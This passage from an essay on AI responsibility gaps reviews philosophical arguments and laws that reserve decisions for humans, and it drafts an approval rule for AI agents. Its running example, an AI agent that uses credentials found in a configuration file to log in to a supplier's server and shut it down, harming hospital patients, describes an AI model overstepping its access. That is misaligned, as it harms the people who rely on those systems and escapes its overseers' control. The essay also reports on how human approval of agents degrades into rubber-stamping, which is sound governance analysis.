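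Søgaard and Stamatiou doubt that this would work. They imagine a spam filter that catches an email containing a child's positive HIV test, and the child dies untreated. They argue that training a neural network involves too much randomness for anyone to sort its errors into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, so developers must be responsible for all of them or for none. They still agree with Tigard that AI creates no special gap, because they think human behaviour is just as hard to sort. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) also point out that we hold one another responsible even though people routinely lack full knowledge and control of what they do.

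The all-or-nothing choice seems mistaken. The developer of a spam filter cannot say which emails it will misfile, but knows that it will misfile some and that a few of those will matter. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) bases a theory of responsibility on this kind of knowledge. In a case close to Sparrow's, a commander sends out an autonomous drone, which mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. Himmelreich says that a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if she gives the order and not otherwise. By this definition, the commander controlled whether there was a risk of bombing the wrong people, but did not control the bombing of those soldiers, because in a similar situation the drone might have chosen another target or none.

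Himmelreich thinks control over a risk is enough for responsibility. A killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. If the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers after an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die, she may have made the right decision, but she still has to answer for it.

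The hospital's IT manager is in a similar position. She controlled whether an agent with wide access was working on the network, so the patients are entitled to ask her why she took that risk. But Himmelreich's argument establishes only that she is answerable. It does not settle when a commander is also to blame, or how improbable a disaster can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took. The culpability gap, which is the main argument for a cap, may therefore remain.

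Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. A gap exists only if blame is fitting but there is no human to blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So either blame is not fitting or there is someone to blame.

A defender of step 2 can avoid this objection, and Tigard's, by dropping the word "gap" and saying instead that people have a duty not to start an activity that may kill others unless someone will be responsible for the deaths. This duty applies before anything goes wrong and doesn't imply that blame is fitting afterwards, but she still has to explain why anyone has it.

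### Whether a gap does any harm

One reason to worry about responsibility gaps is that people who expect to escape blame will stop taking care. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but rejects this worry. If an engineer sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders, her inability to predict its movements does not excuse her, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the danger. Gaps can plausibly arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, so there is no bad behaviour to deter.

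This seems right about how carefully people act, but it doesn't account for how much they do. A company that takes every reasonable precaution, and never pays for the harm that remains, has little reason to consider whether to run a hundred agents or ten thousand. Making it pay for that harm would give it a reason, even if no one was to blame.

Sparrow gives another explanation of why responsibility gaps matter, which is that killing people when no one will be responsible treats them like vermin. Königs replies that this kind of respect is largely symbolic, and that an army could express it in other ways, such as by building monuments to the dead or observing a minute's silence. Königs concludes that it gives "at best a weak pro tanto reason" against using a machine, and that saving a single life would outweigh it. Königs applies the same reply to self-driving cars and work robots.

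The monuments are the least convincing part of this. A monument would not satisfy a family that wants to know why the hospital's server went down. Königs treats responsibility as a message to the victims, but a defender of step 2 can say that victims are owed an explanation whatever message it sends. That supports the premise better, although it justifies demanding answers more than demanding someone to blame.

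Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, accuses Königs of a contradiction, arguing that a responsibility gap that is not a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated this objection and said that if a gap must be a problem by definition, then there are no gaps. The dispute is mostly about how to define "responsibility gap", and it would not help a legislature decide whether to restrict autonomy.

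Champagne's more substantial objection is that if a robot is truly autonomous, nothing its maker did explains its choice, so calling the maker negligent makes no sense. Champagne compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide where to go. But Champagne says that only autonomy in a "strict free-will-like version" has this effect, and today's agents do not have it. OpenAI found that the setup around its models could make them far less likely to attack infrastructure, so what a company does still affects what its agents do. Even the owner of the cartoon revolver would be careless to fire it into a crowd, knowing what the bullets were like.

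### Gaps that spare people tragic choices

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a doctor has two dying patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, and can save only one. Whichever she chooses, she fails someone she had a duty to save. Danaher calls this a tragic choice and says people can cope by convincing themselves that it was not tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the consequences. Handing the choice to another person only moves the distress to them. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to one could relieve everyone, provided that people do not then blame whoever delegated.

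One objection is that whoever delegates a choice remains responsible for the result. Danaher replies that hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget among treatments can be entirely justified in delegating, even if the resulting allocation leaves someone badly off. If nobody would have deserved blame for making a tragic choice themselves, delegating it doesn't let anyone escape blame. Danaher recognizes that companies could pass off ordinary decisions as tragic ones to avoid responsibility, and would require open deliberation before any delegation. Social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

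This defence covers only a small part of what AI agents do. The agent in the hospital case faced no tragic choice, since it could have left the supplier's server running and accepted a higher bill. For tragic choices, Danaher suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable because it hides how it weighed the competing claims. That might comfort the doctor, but the family of the patient who died has a good claim to know what rule the hospital used. It seems possible to spare the doctor blame and still give the family an explanation.

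### The wish to punish and the risk of scapegoats

Danaher was more worried about gaps in 2016, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. When a robot does serious harm, people want someone punished, but there may be nobody who deserves it. Königs reports that Danaher feared this would damage trust in the legal system. The gap Danaher describes is unusually wide, according to Königs, because Danaher denied that mere negligence deserves retribution. Königs answers that courts can still punish careless people to deter others, which might satisfy much of the public. Königs also does not think the law should cater to a desire for retribution.

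People who want a culprit may also pick the wrong one. In the later article, Danaher cites Madeleine Clare Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", in which the human user of an automated driving system is blamed for failures of a design they had no say in. In the hospital, the IT manager who typed the instruction would be an easy target.

These harms are real, but they come from how people react to a gap. They are a weak reason for a cap because a society could instead reduce them by explaining accidents better or protecting employees from unfair dismissal. A cap that required the manager to approve each step might even make her easier to scapegoat.

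### Volunteering to answer

Someone could also fill the gap voluntarily. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argue that a person can accept blame in advance for what a robot does. Maximilian Kiener thinks people can also take responsibility after the harm, by making themselves answerable for it. For example, the hospital group's chief executive could meet the patients, explain why the group used the agent, and accept that she is the right person for them to complain to.

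Consent reduces Sparrow's worry about punishing an officer for something outside the officer's control but does not remove it, because an innocent person does not come to deserve prison by volunteering for it. Answerability is easier to take on, because it commits the volunteer to explaining and perhaps apologizing, which an innocent person can do sincerely.

In practice, the companies with the most to answer for may be the least willing to volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne thinks developers must be pressed to accept it before release, because afterwards they can point out that they did not cause the robot's decision. A law could therefore allow an agent to be used only if a named person or company agrees to answer for it. If that satisfies step 2, step 3 fails, because a less restrictive measure would achieve the same thing as a cap.

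### Missing control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the debate has focused on the wrong problem. They say an agent has a control gap when its control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or, if it is a machine, ought to imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not, however many people die. The difference is that the drunk driver exposed others to an unacceptable risk.

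Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close these gaps, according to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who describe four ways of doing it:

- make the machine a genuine moral agent;
- give its operators enough understanding and influence to correct it;
- surround it with safety barriers;
- restrict the conditions in which it works, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

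They accept that legal restrictions could, in the extreme, leave the people who deploy a machine with almost no discretion.

The danger of a control gap would justify some caps on autonomy, but that is a different reason from a responsibility gap. An agent that will use any credentials it finds has a control gap even before it hurts anyone, and a legislature could forbid such agents without taking a view on blame.

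Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have not fully solved the older problem. They say that if a machine has a control gap, the people who made or regulated it must have failed in their duty. But a dangerous flaw might survive all the testing anyone could reasonably do, in which case either careful people are to blame for it or nobody is.

### Dogs, drugs and large companies

If it were always wrong to impose a risk for which nobody would be to blame, much of ordinary life would be wrong. For example, we let people keep dogs, even though when a gentle dog bites a child for the first time, its careful owner may have done nothing blameworthy. Himmelreich notes that a natural definition of a responsibility gap also covers harm done by animals, and takes this as a reason to ask whether gaps are bad in themselves.

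New medicines raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. If researchers give a drug to 3,000 people and none of them suffers a particular side effect, they can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. A fatal reaction in one patient in 20,000 would probably not show up in the trial, but it would kill about 100 people if two million took the drug, even though everyone involved might have acted well. Societies respond by monitoring drugs after approval, compensating some victims and withdrawing drugs that prove too dangerous.

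Hardly anyone proposes to abolish large organisations because of the problem of many hands. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the philosopher David Copp responds to the problem by treating the organisation itself as a moral agent and blaming it.

Champagne points out that people managed without autonomous robots for almost all of history, so robots are avoidable in a way that human sociopaths are not, but dogs and new drugs are avoidable too. A more promising difference is that an AI agent takes over decisions that a responsible person used to make. Unlike the child bitten by the dog, the hospital's patients once had a claim to someone's reasons, namely those of the technician who would have managed the servers.

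Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this sort of comparison an anthropomorphic mistake. They argue that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child than an adult, and that we don't think anything is missing when a young child is not to blame. That is true of the child, but a hospital that let a young child manage its servers would have to answer for that decision. Replacing a responsible person with something that cannot be responsible does seem to be a loss. That loss is a reason to keep someone answerable for the work, which the hospital could do while still using the agent.

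### One hundred deaths or twenty

Suppose human operators of some machinery cause 100 deaths a year, and someone is to blame for each one. An autonomous system would cause 20, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. If step 2 is an absolute rule, the law must keep the human operators, and 80 more people will die each year so that someone is to blame for every death. The people at risk would probably not choose this, because in a population of one million with the risk spread evenly, each person's annual chance of dying this way would be one in 10,000 with the human operators and one in 50,000 with the autonomous system.

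Step 2 could instead be one reason among others. Let a death with a culprit count as 1 and a death without one count as *k*. The human operators are then preferable only if

20*k* > 100,

so *k* must be greater than 5. A defender would have to say that a death with nobody to blame is more than five times as bad as a death with somebody to blame. If the machine caused 95 deaths, *k* would only have to exceed about 1.05, and a modest preference for having a culprit could decide the matter.

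It isn't even clear that *k* should be more than 1. In the example, all 100 people killed by humans are victims of carelessness or malice. Many of us think being wronged is worse than suffering an accident, and would count the fact that the machine wrongs nobody as another advantage.

Defenders of the premise can reply that the machine's 20 victims might be people who would otherwise have been safe, such as pedestrians who now bear a risk that used to fall on the operators. These people would have a serious complaint about the unfair distribution of risk, but finding someone to blame would not make that distribution fairer. Defenders can also reply that the number of deaths might gradually rise once nobody expects to be blamed. That is a prediction about safety, and the regulator could check it by continuing to count deaths.

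Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that making fewer mistakes than people do is enough to make a machine acceptable, because the right standard for machines may be higher. If a cheap design change would reduce the deaths from 20 to 5 a year, designers who refuse to make it are to blame for the other 15, and the example no longer involves a responsibility gap. If 20 is the best anyone can do, the deaths resemble the sober driver's crash. Forbidding the machine until someone improves it would lead to 80 more deaths a year.

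The premise looks much stronger when applied to criminal punishment. Suppose that human judges convict 100 innocent people a year and an automated court would convict 20. That reduction matters a great deal, but many people would still object to a prison sentence that no person had decided on or could defend, even if the defendant were guilty. Punishment, unlike a machine accident, condemns someone for a reason, and the person punished can fairly expect somebody to hold that reason and stand by it.

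### Where the premise survives

Step 2 therefore does not rule out autonomous agents in general, but it is still a reason to be weighed, one that can justify measures with little burden and decide close cases. It supports a proposal by the philosopher Christian List, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report it, to allow AI systems into high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, can bear responsibility for what they do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that having a representative does not improve control of the machine. A legislature could meet this objection by also requiring safety measures, and neither requirement would cap the system's autonomy.

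A veto is more plausible for deliberate killing, punishment and other exercises of state power over individuals. In these cases someone deliberately does something to a person and claims to be entitled to do it, and the person can demand to know who is making that claim and why. Sparrow's argument concerned killing in war, but the veto is controversial even there. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, share Sparrow's just war assumptions but defend the use of killer robots and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. Königs adds that a weapon could satisfy the usual rules of just conduct in war, by sparing civilians, avoiding disproportionate harm and using no more force than necessary, even if nobody was responsible for what it did.

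The narrower veto would not apply to the agent that shut down the supplier's server, because neither the agent nor anyone at the hospital was deciding anything about the patients. It might apply if a public authority used a similar agent to decide which of the patients should lose their disability benefits.

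## Which decisions does the law already reserve for humans?

Several laws already forbid machines to make certain decisions unless a person approves or reviews them. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules for software that scores, ranks or recommends, before companies began to use AI agents that act on their own. A legislature can still copy plenty of their wording, and the rules' stated purposes show how much weight lawmakers have given to responsibility gaps.

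### Europe's two general rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment with no human involvement. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if legislation authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

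A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone click "approve". European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied the rule to Uber, which had cut off several drivers for suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though the agency lends no money.

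The preamble justifies the rule mainly by the risk of errors and discrimination. An older reason is closer to the responsibility gap, although it concerns people who are responsible but stop doing their job. When the European Commission was drafting the predecessor of Article 22 in 1992, it worried that officials and managers would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and so abdicate their own responsibility.

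Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. The stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking), override the output and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

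For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but the system may act without a person approving each decision. The article is much stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, and the system's logs must identify the people who confirmed it.

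These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most uses and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody specifies exactly who the human overseer is. That is a little unfair, since the act requires the deployer to choose one, though with a great deal of discretion.

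### Firing and discipline in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is narrower and more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. If the employer relies on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

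Suppose a warehouse company has software that ranks 500 workers and flags the bottom ten. Letting the software dismiss them would be illegal. A manager may dismiss them based primarily on the ranking, but somebody must first check each case, and each worker must then receive a written notice with the contact details of a human who can explain more. Neither duty applies if the ranking was a minor factor. The statute doesn't define "primarily", but once a worker's side shows that the company used the software to make the decision, the company must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

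The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so ten unlawful dismissals would cost the warehouse about $5,000 if each counted as one violation. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The version in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) also included the term "deactivation", which usually refers to cutting gig workers off from an app, as Uber did in Amsterdam. Legislators later removed that term too.

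Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, defended it by saying that AI systems are "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments", according to Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. He also said that AI must remain a tool that humans control. His office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* says the bill is meant to prevent abuses and calls it the first such law in the country.

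Labour politics also influenced SB 947. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the state's labour federation sponsored the bill, while the business group CalChamber objected to its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) reports that the new version dropped a requirement that employers warn workers before introducing the software, which Newsom had considered too burdensome. Khari Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, adds that unions had tied their support for any Newsom presidential campaign to nine AI bills, and that he signed seven of them. Yet SB 947 protects few jobs directly, because an employer may still replace a worker with AI as long as a human makes the decision to dismiss.

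### Therapy and insurance denials

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care, on the same day he signed SB 947. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that SB 903 had passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0.

The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), listed five things that AI could not do in psychotherapy without "review and approval by a licensed professional":

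- make therapeutic decisions;
- hold therapeutic conversations with patients, unless the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the tool for that use and it complied with federal privacy law;
- generate diagnoses, assessment results, recommendations or treatment plans;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- judge whether, or how urgently, someone needs therapy.

AI could have added up the score on a standard questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret it. Professional licensing boards would have enforced the rules, including by seeking injunctions.

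SB 903 would have assigned responsibility for mistakes with unusual care. A therapist would have been responsible for using AI appropriately. But if her employer made her use a tool, and a feature outside her control caused a violation, the boards could not have disciplined her for it, and the employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. That would have protected some therapists from becoming the scapegoats Elish describes.

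The bill's supporters mostly argued that it would protect patients. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) cited overreliance on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight, and chatbots whose advice had led to tragic outcomes. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, acknowledged that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the industry group TechNet cited the same shortage in opposing an earlier version of the bill, which it said would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools. Illinois has had a similar law since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

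Rules on health insurance are better established. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that. Regulators can fine insurers, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. In Arizona, a medical director must personally review such a denial and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, wholly or "partly".

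Lawmakers passed these laws mainly out of concern for accuracy, fearing that software would apply average recovery times to atypical patients. A 2023 lawsuit, for example, alleges that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to cut off elderly patients' care, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. That figure may exaggerate the error rate, because the few who appeal probably have the strongest cases.

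### Nuclear weapons and the Geneva talks

US policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the President. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out that decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should control any use of these weapons. The next month, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out the President's decision requires positive human action. None of these statements sets a penalty for a breach.

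The reason to reserve nuclear launch decisions for humans is the danger of a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The case for having a person check such warnings doesn't depend on a theory of blame, and having someone to hold responsible would matter little after a nuclear war.

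No treaty yet reserves for humans the decision to kill with conventional weapons, eleven years after Human Rights Watch called for a ban. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week-long UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but their proposal failed.

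The talks take place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the outcome leaves open whether any future measures would be binding. The veto on machine decisions therefore has the least legal force over autonomous weapons, where Sparrow's argument for it is strongest.

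### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the first government framework written specifically for AI agents. The framework is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, and to divide responsibility clearly among developers, deployers and users.

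The framework also recommends checkpoints at which a human must approve the agent's next step. It suggests placing them before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting files or making payments. Unusual behaviour, such as entering a system outside the scope of the agent's work, should also trigger a checkpoint. The framework warns that approvers may come to trust an agent too much, and advises organisations to train them and audit whether their oversight works.

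The framework explicitly justifies human checkpoints on grounds of responsibility. Organisations remain accountable for what their agents do, and the checkpoints are meant to make that accountability meaningful.

### Why lawmakers reserved these decisions

None of the binding laws described above is based mainly on concern about responsibility gaps. SB 947 and the insurance rules are mostly about accuracy, and so is much of Article 22. The AI Act aims to protect safety and fundamental rights, and the Illinois law on therapy aims to protect patients from unqualified care. The European rules also reflect a concern for dignity, the belief that nobody should be merely an object of a computer's calculations. Union pressure helped SB 947 pass, although the law does more to promote fair treatment than to save jobs. Responsibility is a leading reason only in the proposals for a weapons treaty and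 in Singapore's framework, neither of which is binding.

In most cases where the law reserves a decision for a human, there was no gap in legal responsibility to fill. If software wrongly selects a worker for dismissal, the employer has still dismissed her and she can sue, just as a patient can sue an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for an operation. A law that adds a human to the process gives these people someone who has looked at their case and can be asked about it. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, such laws address accountability gaps but not the culpability gap.

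Firing a worker or refusing a patient treatment also means exercising power over an individual, and the demand for a responsible human is strongest in such cases. Existing law would have done little to stop the hospital's agent. Article 22 and SB 947 would not apply, because the agent made no decisions about patients or employees. Managing a hospital's IT costs is also unlikely to be a high-risk use under the AI Act. The agent would have triggered Singapore's checkpoints twice, but only if the hospital had chosen to adopt them.

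### Choices in drafting a rule

A legislature that wanted to require human authorization for some of an agent's actions would first have to say which ones. SB 903 used a list, and Article 22 uses a general standard, "similarly significantly affects". With a list, people know in advance what they may do, and a programmer can often build it into software, but it goes out of date. A general standard can cover actions that nobody thought of, but somebody has to apply it to each action, and when an agent takes hundreds of steps an hour, the agent itself would usually have to do this.

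The law must also specify how much automation triggers the duty. If it covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, companies can avoid it by adding a token reviewer, which is why European courts have had to read the word broadly. "Primarily" covers more cases but requires finding out how much a score influenced a manager. Agents make this easier in one respect, because the log should show whether a person approved a step, such as shutting down a server, before the agent took it.

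The timing of human review matters more for agents than for scoring software. Under Article 22, a lender that relies on the contract exception can let software refuse a loan and have a human reconsider later. This works because the lender can still grant the loan. But if an agent misses a test result and the patient is harmed, later review can't undo the harm. A human therefore has to approve actions that are hard to reverse before the agent takes them, while later review may be enough for other actions.

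Finally, a human has to be identifiable. SB 947 entitles a dismissed worker to the contact details of a human, who need not be the one who reviewed her case. California's insurance law goes further by requiring the written denial sent to a patient's doctor to include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for it. That seems better if the purpose is to have someone answer for the decision.

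### A rule for the hospital's agent

A rule for AI agents that drew on these laws might read as follows.

1. An AI agent may not take a consequential action until a named person has approved that particular action.
2. An action is consequential if it
   - uses a credential, or enters a computer system, that the deployer has not listed for the task;
   - deletes, changes or switches off something that the deployer cannot itself restore within an hour; or
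   - spends more than an amount that the deployer has set in advance.
3. The person who approves must have authority over the system affected. If it belongs to another organisation, someone there must approve.
4. The request must state what the agent will do, who relies on the system and how to undo the action. If the agent does not know one of these things, the request must say so.
5. The deployer must keep a record of each request and the approver's name, and is liable to a penalty for any consequential action without approval, whether or not it causes harm.

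Applied to the hospital case, the rule would have stopped two of the agent's five main steps.

| The agent's step | Approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closes unused accounts | No | The hospital can reopen them within an hour |
| Moves old files to cheaper storage | No | The hospital still has the files and can quickly get them back |
| Finds credentials in a configuration file | No | The agent has not yet used them |
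| Logs in to the supplier's server | Yes | Neither the credentials nor the server is on the list |
| Shuts the server down | Yes | The hospital cannot restore another company's server itself |

It is better to stop the agent at login, before anything has gone wrong. Ordinary software can detect the problem there by comparing an address with a list, without judging what the server does. A rule that covered only actions with "serious effects" might have failed here, because the agent had detected only that the server added to the monthly bill.

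Clause 3 matters just as much. The hospital's IT manager had no right to authorize access to a supplier's server, and might have approved a request to remove an unexplained cost. Someone at the supplier would be far more likely to know that the server was sending test results to the wards.

The rule would still miss some harm. An account that looks unused might run a nightly backup or an alarm, and an hour's interruption could be serious even if the hospital then restored the account. A shorter time limit would catch more of these cases, but somebody would have to read more requests.

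Safety alone would justify clauses 1 and 2. The responsibility gap argument explains why the rule also requires a named person who has the information needed to judge the request and authority over the system. Whether that person would really be responsible depends on whether people in this position check what they approve.

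## Does requiring human approval make anyone responsible?

The rule drafted for the hospital's agent requires a named person to approve each consequential action. The rule closes the responsibility gap only if it is fair to hold her responsible for the actions she approves.

### What an approver needs

For someone who approves an agent's actions, Matthias's conditions of knowledge, free choice and real alternatives come to five requirements:

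- She knows what the agent is about to do and what is likely to follow. A request to "shut down server 14" is not enough if she has no idea what server 14 does.
- She has time to read the request and look into anything odd.
- She is competent to judge it.
- She can refuse, and her refusal stops the agent.
- She will not suffer for refusing. A manager whose bonus depends on the savings is under pressure to say yes.

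An approver's responsibility depends on whether she had the opportunity to meet these requirements. If she had an hour to read a request and ignored it, she can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know what it said. But if her employer allowed her only four seconds, not knowing is a good excuse, and the people who set the pace have more to explain than she does.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

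In 2023 patients sued the US health insurer Cigna over PxDx, a process its doctors used to review claims. ProPublica had reported that PxDx denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). No doctor can consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, however competent or free to disagree they are.

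No court has yet decided whether the figure is right. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims but let those for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the two sides had agreed to coordinate witness questioning with a similar case in Connecticut.

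The defendant is Cigna, not the doctors. The surviving claims depend partly on the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains. So a requirement for human review may be of some use to patients even if the reviewers barely look, because it gives patients a commitment to hold the company to.

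The power to refuse can also have little practical effect. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told US labour regulators that the company's system automatically generated warnings and dismissals for slow warehouse workers "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said that supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) connects the episode to what the researcher Ben Wagner calls "quasi-automation", in which people only rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. We would need to know how often Amazon's supervisors overrode the system, and what happened to them when they did, to tell whether they were doing this.

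### How people respond when an agent asks permission

The best recent data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, its default was to ask users for permission before acting. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure proves little by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless and rightly approved.

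Anthropic tested whether people would notice a harmful permission request. It hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which judges each command before the agent runs it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

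The humans blocked six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a human check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Another 110 dangerous commands would still have got past both.

People may review commands more carefully at work than the testers did, because the testers' own code was not at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. But earlier research had similar results. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight simulation in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3%. It also describes *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 analysis of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage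 points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Some of that change could be justified trust, if the code was good. The planted commands in the test are stronger evidence because approving them was always a mistake.

Many users stop reviewing individual steps. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It advises governments not to require approval of every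 action, which would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than this suggests. Users interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32% of cases), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. So we know that experienced users steer their agents, but not that they would catch a dangerous command. Software is also unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it, whereas a hospital can't test a shutdown on its patients first.

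### Green's review of 41 policies

Lawmakers were requiring human oversight long before such data on agents existed. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful", but they broadly agreed that the human must be able to overrule the system, understand it, and weigh all relevant information.

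Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release, but often to detain people it rated safe. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how a system works can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because agencies adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

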